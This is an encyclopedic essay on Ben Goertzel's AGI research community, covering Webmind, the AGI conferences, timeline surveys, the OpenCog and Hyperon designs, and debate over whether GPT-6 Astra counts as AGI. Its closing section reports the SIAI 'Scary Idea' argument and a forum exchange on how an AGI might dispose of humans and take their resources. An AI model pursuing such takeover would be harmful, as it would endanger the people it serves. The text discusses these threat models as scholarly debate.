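# Ben Goertzel's AGI research community: the AGI conferences, Novamente, OpenCog and the dispute over AI risk

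## Artificial general intelligence as a research goal, and the belief that it was near

Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher and entrepreneur who has spent about thirty years trying to build a machine with general intelligence and persuading others to try. He took a doctorate in mathematics, taught at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia, and left academia in 1997 to start the first of several companies. The research community that grew up around him gave the field its present name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of task at about the human level or beyond. Its members have met at a conference every year since 2008 but have never agreed on how to build AGI. Most of them believed that people could build it within decades, and Goertzel often thought it would take only years, at a time when admitting such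 a belief could hurt a researcher's reputation.

That belief had once been ordinary. According to Pei Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that he still updates, AI researchers first aimed to build thinking machines, but the ambitious early projects failed, and the mainstream turned to special-purpose programs during the 1970s and 1980s. Goertzel's circle calls such programs "narrow AI". The usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which played superbly but could do nothing else. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) complained that the field "almost entirely focuses on highly specialized problems" and had left general intelligence to science fiction.

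### Webmind

Goertzel's first large attempt at what he then called "real AI" was Webmind Inc., a New York company with six co-founders that planned to write the first truly intelligent program and then sell it. The fullest account is his own, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001). He wrote it a week after the company closed on 2 April 2001, so it is vivid but not entirely neutral.

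Webmind's design started from the psynet model, a theory Goertzel had developed as an academic. The model treats a mind as a large population of small software agents that recognize patterns in one another and create new agents. The Webmind engineers grouped these agents into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and motivation. Agents resembling a neural network found loose associations between ideas, and these guided the reasoning agents. A process modelled on natural selection produced new concepts, which the reasoning agents checked. Goertzel's later designs, Novamente and OpenCog, also combined several methods in one mind.

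Webmind's first money came from the family of a co-founder, Lisa Pazer, and would have lasted only a few months. A Wall Street Journal column then attracted investment from wealthy readers, and a small Chicago venture firm and Andy Siciliano, a retired head of currency trading at the bank UBS, invested after them. The staff grew to 130, of whom 60 worked in Brazil. To earn money in the meantime, Webmind offered a program that predicted financial markets, partly by reading the news. By Goertzel's account, the program worked but hardly anyone would buy it, because investors had heard too many such promises.

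At the start of 2001 the engineers ran all the modules together for the first time. Hundreds of interacting parameters made the system very hard to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to begin teaching it. By then the internet bubble had burst. An overseas media company backed out of an investment after eight months of negotiation, part of a rescue funding round fell through, and the money ran out.

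Goertzel blamed Webmind's failure more on bad luck, poor marketing and impatient funding than on the AI itself. He thought five years of funding would have been about right. His own chronology gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In 1999 he thought real intelligence was "just around the corner", but the engineers then had to rewrite the core. By the end of 2000 they were "basically done engineering". When Webmind Inc. announced its likely bankruptcy, its managers had scheduled the human-level engine for completion in mid-2002. Goertzel and Wang hoped to continue the work through the Real AI Institute with $500,000 in donations, and the institute promised a "baby digital mind" by the end of March 2002. Neither was completed. From 1999 to 2001 the estimated time remaining stayed at around a year, which is roughly what one would expect if the developers had not yet recognized the hardest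 part of the problem.

Another early backer has drawn attention since. Coda Story reported in April 2026 that Jeffrey Epstein's foundation gave Goertzel a $100,000 grant in 2001.

The people behind the name "artificial general intelligence" had worked at Webmind before it closed. Wang had been its first paid employee, and Cassio Pennachin had run the Brazilian team. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had also worked for Goertzel.

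### Who named AGI, and what they meant by it

Around 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin were gathering chapters for a book on broad, powerful AI. They knew their working title, "Real AI", would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel has also said that it may have been Peter Voss, who was in the same email discussion. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred "strong AI", but Goertzel disliked the implication that everybody else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used the phrase for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

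Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the phrase before Legg, in a 1997 article on future technologies and their dangers. He applied it to systems that could replace human brains in work such as running a factory or piloting an aircraft. Goertzel found out years later. Legg probably reinvented the term, and the book spread it. Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang to 2006. Springer issued the hardcover on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date.

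In that volume Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term". Including this timescale in the definition helps to explain why the field's members kept discussing when AGI would arrive.

Goertzel's working definition of intelligence is "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Deep Blue scores poorly by this definition because it pursues a fairly complex goal in a very simple environment. Goertzel deliberately left human beings out of the definition. He thought "human level" set the target too low, and found it unclear what the phrase could mean for a mind built on quite different lines (Goertzel 2007). Wang and Goertzel, also in 2007, wrote that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". The 'experience' condition means that AGI depends on what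 a system can learn rather than on what it already knows. Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013), in *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, described systems that cope with environments they do not know in advance and with tasks they were not designed for.

Later definitions tend to be economic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that can handle at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Gubrud's original sense of the term was closer to this than to Goertzel's. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. One that could do every existing office job but could not learn a new one might meet the economic standard and fail Goertzel's, while a digital infant of the sort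 Webmind hoped to raise, quick to learn but not yet employable, would meet Goertzel's and fail the economic one.

### From a free workshop to a society

Goertzel at first wanted money and collaborators for his own project rather than a new field, as he told Luke Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). The push to build a field came from Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in human immortality. Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI was a good route to it. Klein tried and failed to raise money from investors, and concluded that AGI needed a better reputation first. The two organized a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006 through the non-profit Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), which Klein directed. Attendance was free, and they paid the costs themselves, with Klein paying most.

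About forty researchers attended the 2006 meeting. dblp's *AGI 2006* lists a collection of definitions of intelligence by Legg and Marcus Hutter, and a panel on the bottlenecks and "how soon to AGI?". Academics such as Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, along with Sam Adams of IBM, met outspoken futurists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about AI later became the subject of the community's main dispute with outsiders. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two camps was. He told Muehlhauser that many of the academics already had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of looking foolish.

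The first full conference, AGI-08, met in Memphis in 2008. The schedule on the AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference* page lists talks by John Laird on Soar, one of the oldest attempts at a general model of the mind, and by Goertzel's group on virtual animals in the online world Second Life, as well as a panel called "Catalyzing the Coming AGI Renaissance". The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence followed in 2009 under Wang, who chose to publish a small number of good papers. The AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs and which runs both the conference and the journal, registered as a non-profit in 2011. The conference has stayed fairly small in format. The 2013 meeting in Beijing still had a single track of talks, though its authors came from 23 countries. The nineteenth meeting, AGI-26, took place in San Francisco from 27 to 30 July 2026, and the AGI Society's *Events* page lists the neuroscientist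 Karl Friston, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the AI critic Gary Marcus among the speakers.

Goertzel concedes that it is hard to say how much all this changed AI, though his best guess is that it had "serious impact". The vocabulary certainly caught on, and Wang now has the opposite complaint, that people use "AGI" and "large language model" as synonyms and have never heard of the other approaches.

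### What the members disagreed about

Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about method on purpose. Three programmes that appeared there give an idea of how far apart the methods were.

Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. Before each action, it considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so a program one bit shorter counts double. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. No computer can carry out the calculation, even in principle. Hutter's reduced version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Sergey Pankov presented another approximation in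 Memphis.

Wang argues that a definition of intelligence that assumes unlimited computation leaves out the whole problem. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) rests on the idea that intelligence is what a system needs when it has too little knowledge and time. Each belief in NARS has a frequency, the share of the evidence in its favor, and a confidence that grows with the amount of evidence. If three of four observed ravens were black, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 0.75 and, with the usual setting, a confidence of 4/(4+1), or 0.8. After 300 black ravens out of 400, the frequency is unchanged and the confidence is above 0.99. New evidence can always change both numbers, and the system answers with whatever it has worked out so far.

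Franklin based his LIDA system on human psychology. It is a cognitive architecture, a fixed arrangement of memory, perception and decision modules that imitates the organization of a human mind. LIDA runs in short cycles. In each cycle, it perceives its situation, selects the most pressing item through a competition for attention, makes that item available to all the modules (Franklin's version of consciousness), and chooses an action. Deliberation or planning takes many cycles.

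All three researchers wanted to explain intelligence as a whole, which gave them enough in common for a conference, but they would have judged success differently. Wang classes AIXI and NARS as attempts to capture a general principle and LIDA as an attempt to reproduce human behavior, and he warns that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach another. He puts OpenCog in another category, attempts to reproduce the mind's functions. He groups ChatGPT with LIDA under behavior, although ChatGPT relies on a single technique while LIDA combines many modules.

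### The AGI-09 survey

In March 2009, at the second AGI conference, Goertzel, the risk researcher Seth Baum and the sociologist Ted Goertzel asked 21 attendees when AGI would arrive. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) formally reports the survey, but most of the detail about the respondents comes from a magazine version, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Eleven respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Eight worked at independent AI groups, information technology organizations or large corporations, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research.

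The survey had four milestones: passing a Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. The organizers suggested an hour-long Turing test to people who asked, since a chatbot might fake its way through five minutes. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Individual answers varied a good deal. On the chart in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 42% expected a pass within ten to twenty years. Nobody thought superhuman AI would come before the other milestones, but respondents disagreed about the order of the other three. One expected Nobel-level science before the Turing test, because a machine that clever would have to hide its superiority to pass as human.

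They also disagreed about the danger. Four put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built AGI first.

Most respondents thought that $100 billion a year in new funding would bring the dates forward by only a few years (a typo made it $1 billion on some forms). Several thought it would slow progress by drawing scholars into administration or crushing dissenting approaches. The respondents preferred spreading modest grants among many groups, and a majority expected human-level AI to come from integrating several techniques. These answers have held up less well than the dates, because the large language models of the 2020s came from very expensive, concentrated work on one family of methods, the kind of effort the respondents distrusted. Because that money was spent, nobody can test their forecasts for a world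 without it.

AI Impacts points out that people who travel to an AGI conference already think AGI is coming, which may have skewed the 2009 survey. A poll that Goertzel and colleagues mention suggests how large this effect might be. At a 2006 meeting for AI's fiftieth anniversary, academics who mostly did not work on AGI answered a question about when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The comparison is rough, because the question set a higher bar than a Turing test. Still, the 2009 survey had only 21 respondents, drawn from a small, self-selected part of the profession that expected AGI.

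### Goertzel's own dates

Goertzel was usually more optimistic than his respondents. After the missed Webmind deadlines, he became a little more careful to state conditions. His 2014 book is titled *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, where the Singularity is the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. It had not happened ten years later. Because the forecast was conditional, Goertzel can reply that the world put its effort elsewhere, but the condition also makes the forecast close to untestable. The dates he gave in later forecasts have not yet passed. He told Future Timeline (2018) that AGI at the human level or beyond could well arrive within the next decade, and by the mid-2020s he was usually naming a year around 2029.

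Goertzel made his best forecast, a less famous one, in early 2007. He estimated that perhaps 50 of the 2,000 people at a typical AI conference would talk about human-level AI, and predicted that one exciting announcement would revive the subject within 5 to 15 years. Deep learning took off in 2012 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so his timing was about right, though the announcement didn't come from anyone in his community.

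The general mood has also moved towards Goertzel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) and the public were the most over-cautious about AI. AI experts were also too cautious, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd did not score Goertzel, and optimists' success in 2025 and 2026 does not vindicate a promise about 2002. It does make the survey's 2040 median look cautious, though most AI researchers would have thought it wild in 2009.

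### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

In September 2026 the community had to consider whether an existing system was AGI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither defined the term. On 10 September the AGI Society responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's published results with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the years.

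The list includes Turing's imitation game, tests of robots, employment and scientific discovery, and a ten-task challenge by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Astra's scores ranged from high to middling: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, 57.2% on the expert exam Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Many of the proposed tests had not been tried on Astra, and for the imitation game the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also declined to credit Astra with everything OpenAI announced around that time. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem in mathematics.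 According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. Independent mathematicians had not yet scrutinized the proof when the society wrote.

The result most relevant to the community's definition comes from ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. That is close to "tasks for which nobody designed them". Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. Which score counts depends on whether that preserved reasoning is considered part of the system or outside help. Human test-takers can remember their earlier reasoning, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison, at least for judging what the model can do when its makers set it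 up properly. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The AGI Society gave no verdict. Twenty years after the Bethesda workshop, it wrote, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Some scholars think it is a mistake to demand a single test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an argument from UC San Diego that AGI is already here. Its proponents look at tiers of evidence, from ordinary conversation to olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, much as people judge one another's intelligence, and they require neither perfection nor mastery of every field. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, using the 90%-of-tasks definition, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, put the date at 2050. Both groups were looking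 at much the same machines, and a good part of the 24-year gap between them comes from the definition. Wang, who has worked in the field since Webmind, regards any announcement that AGI has arrived, or will in a given year, as a personal opinion.

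## The design behind Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's plan for building AGI has stayed roughly the same since Webmind. It combines several learning and reasoning methods that work on one shared memory. His company Novamente developed a closed-source version. In 2008 the team released large parts of the code as the open-source project OpenCog, with seed funding from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the group around Yudkowsky. In the early 2020s some of OpenCog's developers began an almost complete rewrite called Hyperon. CogPrime is the full AGI design that Goertzel intended to run on OpenCog. Goertzel's *CogPrime* (2012) gives an overview, and a two-volume book of more than 1,000 pages gives the details. The second volume is Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller's *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (2014).

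### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel's central hypothesis is that combining methods that are each inadequate alone can produce human-level intelligence, if the methods fit together closely enough. He calls this cognitive synergy, and in 2012 he thought it was the main thing AI lacked.

The argument starts from combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply at every step of a search. A reasoner that can draw on 100 facts at each step has ten billion possible five-step chains of inference, and a program that writes other programs by trial and error has a similar problem. Goertzel doubts that any single algorithm can manage such searches for every kind of knowledge a mind needs, at least on affordable hardware. But different methods have difficulty with different problems. If they share a memory, a result from one can rule out most of the options another would have to search, so the combined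 system might solve problems that none of its parts could solve alone.

Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to define cognitive synergy precisely. A method is "stuck" when it can find no step that it rates, with high confidence, as likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. Two methods have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. They must differ enough to get stuck in different places, but have enough in common that one can use the other's half-finished work. Goertzel's example is a system that has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to work out whether Bob is helpful. Translating the problem into a form suited to evolutionary learning, solving it there and translating the answer back may take less computation than using logic throughout.

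Much of this is hard to dispute, since searches do explode and a good hint does shrink them. The doubtful premise is that, on realistic problems, the methods get stuck at different times and translating between them takes less computation than it saves. One could test this by running each method alone and then all of them together, with the same total computing power, on problems of increasing size. If synergy makes the system scale, the combination's advantage should grow with problem size. Goertzel admitted in 2017 that his arguments for synergy inside CogPrime were "hand-wavy".

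### How a virtual dog might learn to fetch

Fetching a stick is a convenient example of how the full CogPrime design should work, because Novamente's best-known demonstrations were virtual dogs. The dogs Novamente built were simpler than that design.

CogPrime keeps the dog's knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network whose nodes and links are both called Atoms. There might be nodes for the stick, the teacher and the action of dropping something, and a link recording that praise followed when the dog dropped the stick at the teacher's feet. A link can join more than two Atoms and can point to other links, so the AtomSpace can hold a statement about a statement, or a whole program. Each statement has a truth value with two parts: strength, the estimated probability that it is true, and confidence, which rises with the amount of evidence. Atoms also have attention values. Short-term importance affects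 which Atoms get processor time, and long-term importance affects which ones stay in memory.

Economic attention allocation (ECAN) adjusts the attention values by treating importance as a currency. Atoms gain importance as "wages" when they help to achieve the system's goals, lose some as "rent", and pass some to associated Atoms. After the praise, importance would spread to "stick", "drop" and "teacher", and much less to a tree in the background. The Atoms with the highest short-term importance make up the system's working memory.

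The dog still needs a program for fetching. MOSES, the evolutionary part of the design, starts from a short seed program, perhaps "go to the stick and grab it", creates variants, scores them and develops the best ones further. It rewrites candidates in a standard form so that it doesn't waste effort on programs that differ only in wording, and it builds a statistical model of what the good ones have in common. Eventually a variant adds "go to the teacher and drop it", and its score jumps. For easy programs, CogPrime has a simpler method called hill-climbing, which improves a program through small changes and might be enough for fetching.

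Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) handles uncertain inference, such as whether the same program will work when the teacher throws a ball. It could also help MOSES if none of the early variants earned praise, which would leave evolution with nothing to select. PLN might infer from a record of another dog's success that praise follows when an object ends up beside the teacher, and MOSES could then start from programs that bring an object there. Each successful fetch would give PLN more evidence.

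### One PLN deduction

Suppose the system needs to know what share of thrown things the dog can carry. Let A be thrown things, B sticks, and C things the dog can carry. The standard deduction formula, as given by Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, is:

s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

Suppose 80% of thrown things are sticks (s_AB = 0.8) and the dog can carry 90% of sticks (s_BC = 0.9). Sticks make up 20% of all objects (s_B = 0.2), and the dog can carry 30% of all objects (s_C = 0.3). Carriable sticks then account for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of thrown things. Among all objects that are not sticks, the dog can carry (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9)/0.8 = 15%. Applying that rate to the 20% of thrown things that are not sticks adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the estimated share of thrown things the dog can carry is 0.75.

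The calculation assumes that whether someone throws an object is independent of whether the dog can carry it, both among sticks and among everything else. But people choose what to throw. If a teacher throws only small things, the true answer is 100%, and if the teacher throws only oversized sticks and boulders, it is zero. All four inputs could be the same in both cases, as long as thrown things are rare (at most one object in 40, with these numbers).

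PLN allows other assumptions. One alternative treats each concept as a sphere in a space of features, and gives 0.72 here. Goertzel calls that assumption crude and the independence assumption "arguably even more crude", and notes that other probabilistic methods rely on similar ones. Errors matter more in long chains, where each conclusion becomes the next premise. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008) has a chapter on how these errors grow.

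The inputs s_B and s_C also depend on context. "Cat" is a more probable term than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life, but much less probable in cosmic physics. Wang's NARS avoids the problem by not assigning probabilities to single terms. PLN began as an attempt to keep some of NARS's ideas within probability theory. Goertzel found that when the term probabilities are very uncertain, the two systems often give nearly the same value for strength multiplied by confidence.

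### What the teams built and measured

Novamente kept Webmind's mixture of methods but organized them differently. Webmind looped through a population of agents, each with its own functions, while Novamente looped through the methods and applied them to the AtomSpace. This design suited ordinary computers better. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, credit Novamente with research papers and "limited practical deployments", especially in language processing and signal analysis.

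In 2007 and 2008 the team used a variant of the software to control dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned new behavior from imitation and reward, responded to simple English, and explored on their own. Goertzel wrote that their intelligence was not closely comparable to that of real dogs. His overview doesn't say how many attempts a trick took or how often the dogs failed. In 2009 and 2010 the team connected OpenCog to a Nao robot, but the link to the robot's movement software was "extremely simplistic". Commercial users mostly took one or two components, such as MOSES for analysing biological data, so their work could show that a component was useful but couldn't test whether the whole design worked.

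Two small experiments did examine synergy directly. In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (2014), Belayneh, Iklé and colleagues ran PLN with ECAN on two standard logic problems. They found that PLN performed adequately and that ECAN "offers little added value". They suspected that the problems contained too few distractions for attention to matter.

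In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) therefore added noise to one of the two problems, which involves working out who smokes from facts about friendships. The noise consisted of random smokers with five acquaintances each. When PLN reached a surprising conclusion, ECAN raised the importance of the Atoms involved, and PLN then favored important Atoms in its next inferences. Over 100 runs, the time PLN took to reach the right conclusions was erratic but stayed in about the same range as the noise increased. Without ECAN, PLN never reached them once there was appreciable noise.

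That is a real example of one method overcoming another's weakness, but the experimenters called it a toy problem. They added the kind of difficulty they expected ECAN to remove, and they adjusted ECAN along the way by capping working memory at 30 Atoms. Unguided PLN is also a weak baseline for comparison, and a simpler way of ignoring irrelevant people might have done as well as ECAN. Nobody has finished building the full CogPrime design, so it hasn't been tested in this way.

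OpenCog became much better known through Sophia, a humanlike robot from Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship in October 2017, and television interviews gave many viewers the impression that it could think. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who had built up Facebook's AI research, dismissed the project as "Potemkin AI", a show that misled the public about what AI could do.

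Goertzel had already said in interviews that Sophia was not an AGI. He explained that the robot used different software at different times, including prepared scripts, a chatbot and experimental OpenCog control, and he defended combining speech with expressive movement as serious engineering. He also thought a lifelike face helped people believe that AGI might be near. His explanation is reasonable as engineering, but in giving it he conceded much of LeCun's point. An audience couldn't tell whether it was watching OpenCog or a script, so Sophia's performances were not evidence for the design.

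In May 2026, OpenCog's GitHub page listed PLN, the attention system, the original MOSES and the Sophia software as "fossils". Its current maintainers called them educational, fun and useful for validating some ideas, but "unworkable". The AtomSpace is still in active use. The maintainers, who have taken a different path from Goertzel, were judging particular programs, and the Hyperon team plans new versions of PLN, MOSES and ECAN. Still, OpenCog stopped developing three of the four components in the fetch example without a demonstration that they could solve a hard problem together.

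### Hyperon and MeTTa

By about 2020, OpenCog's developers were finding it hard to scale and use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a deep learning library, but the combination was inefficient because OpenCog was so much slower than modern neural network software. This was a serious weakness, since OpenCog's design depended on combining methods and neural networks were by then the most successful method available.

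Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and the theory of cognitive synergy, and adds a programming language called MeTTa (Meta Type Talk). Goertzel had decided in the 1990s that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, after seeing people spend whole careers on it. He thinks this case is different because the team already had many specific things it wanted to write.

MeTTa programs sit in the AtomSpace alongside the facts they use. A short example, adapted from Goertzel and colleagues, is:

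```
(= (croaks Fritz) True)
(= (eat_flies Fritz) True)
(= (frog $x) (and (croaks $x) (eat_flies $x)))
! (frog Fritz)
```

The exclamation mark makes the interpreter evaluate a line immediately, and `$x` is a variable. The interpreter searches the AtomSpace for an equality whose left side matches `(frog Fritz)`, finds the third line, and replaces the question with "does Fritz croak and eat flies?" It looks up both parts the same way and returns `True`.

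The rule about frogs is itself an entry in the AtomSpace, so another MeTTa program could retrieve it, add a condition to exclude toads, and store the new version. Potapov objects to writing everything in a language such as Python because the code would lie outside the system's knowledge, where its reasoning methods couldn't examine it. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, Goertzel (2021) describes MeTTa mathematically as a set of rules for rewriting the network that contains them. This makes self-modification easy to express, but finding modifications that are improvements involves another enormous search.

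SingularityNET, the blockchain-based AI foundation that Goertzel leads, pays for much of the work. Some of the recent research aims to integrate neural networks more closely with the rest of the system. *ActPC-Geom* (2025), for instance, explores active predictive coding, in which parts of a network learn by reducing their own prediction errors. The goal is a system that combines neural and symbolic learning and keeps learning as data arrive. In May 2026 OpenCog's page still listed Hyperon as "being developed". Hyperon has no well-known score on the benchmarks used to compare large language models (LLMs), so it is hard to judge what the design can do.

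### Do LLMs lack the right architecture?

In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that human-level AGI would "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", and they included current LLMs and "anything centered on these" in that category. CogPrime has separate but connected memories for facts, procedures, experiences and goals, plus an explicit logic for uncertain knowledge. An LLM learns to predict text, and any of these abilities it has must emerge from that training. In 2024 Goertzel still said that LLMs, despite their often remarkable successes, fail at logical reasoning in "glaring and well-documented ways".

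GPT-6 Astra's mathematics results, and its part in formalizing and verifying a proof, have made it much harder to defend the idea that LLMs are basically unsuited to logic. Its developers didn't need PLN or an AtomSpace to achieve this. Later models overcame many of the particular failures of earlier ones, so those failures were a poor guide to the limits of the approach.

Supporters of Goertzel's view can answer that the most capable systems are no longer just LLMs. An agent may combine an LLM with a search tool, a stored memory and a proof checker, which applies exact symbolic rules. The LLM proposes a proof, the checker rejects a faulty step, and the LLM uses the error message to guide its next attempt. This looks a good deal like cognitive synergy. The AGI Society comparison also offers some support, since Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning.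 That result shows that the software around the network matters, although the adapter kept the model's own reasoning and didn't supply a different method.

A cleaner example of mixing methods comes from outside Goertzel's community. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, an evolutionary program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with a leading neural entry from the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the combination beat either method alone. The largest LLMs score far higher but cost much more to run. AlexNot is therefore good evidence that symbolic methods are useful where computing power is scarce, but weaker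 evidence that AGI requires them.

The disagreement is partly about how closely the components must be integrated. Goertzel wanted "white box" connections, through which components could influence one another while they worked, and expected that "black box" connections would not produce robust intelligence in robots. An LLM and a proof checker exchange proposed proofs and error messages, which is much closer to a black-box connection. If agents of this kind reach AGI, Goertzel will have been right to favor combining methods, but probably wrong that the methods need such close integration, and wrong about systems centered on LLMs.

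Hyperon might still have an advantage where data is scarce. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) argues this for both Hyperon and NARS, on the grounds that scaling is bringing diminishing returns and that most problems lack large amounts of training data. Hyperon's developers have yet to show that it would outperform an LLM agent given the same few examples of an unfamiliar task and the same amount of computing.

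## Goertzel's case against the "Scary Idea", premise by premise

Goertzel's main opponents in the argument about AI risk had once collaborated with him. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind in New York and tried to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about how to make it safe. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky also showed them Flare, a programming language he was designing to create AGI himself. Yudkowsky led the founding of SIAI in 2000 and later wrote a chapter for Goertzel's AGI volume.

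The two groups were closest in 2008, when SIAI put seed money into OpenCog. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at SIAI, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as SIAI's head, the relationship weakened and SIAI decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

In 2010 Goertzel blogged about his AGI project, and SIAI sympathizers filled the comments with hopes that it would fail, because they believed success would kill everyone. One compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied on 29 October with an essay, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, which is also on the website of IEET, a futurist think tank.

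### What Goertzel rejected

Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that moving toward advanced AGI without first having a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something close to that, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". SIAI called such a design Friendly AI.

Goertzel accepted a weaker claim, that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. He thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, began a long written debate with him by listing what they agreed on (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). Both expected AGI this century, considered it a potential existential risk, and thought that a good result would take careful effort. They disagreed about how likely disaster was.

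Goertzel complained that nobody at SIAI had ever written down a clear argument for the high probability. Muehlhauser conceded this. The view was common at SIAI, he said, but no one had published a formal case for it that satisfied him. Goertzel had therefore put one together himself, from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon lose its respect for them.
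- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff (a rise to far greater intelligence too fast for people to steer) is fairly likely.
- A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without proven Friendliness will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He agreed that the conclusion follows from these. He didn't accept the premises.

### Minds nobody would pick at random

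Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connectedness that discourages harming others. He wasn't confident either way.

Readers of LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, tried to improve on this when they discussed Goertzel's essay. One suggested that a very intelligent AGI would cooperate with people, because killing them would mean giving up endless profitable trades. This relies on the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day an AGI can make 1,000 computer chips or 100 chairs, and a person can make one chip or one chair. The AGI gives up ten chips for each chair it makes and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the person sells chairs to the AGI for five chips each. Other readers pointed out that this assumes the AGI can't replace its trading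 partner. The argument therefore fails for the kind of AGI that people worry about. Such an AGI could turn the person's land, energy and raw materials into a machine that makes 1,000 chips a day, far more than the five a day it saves by trading.

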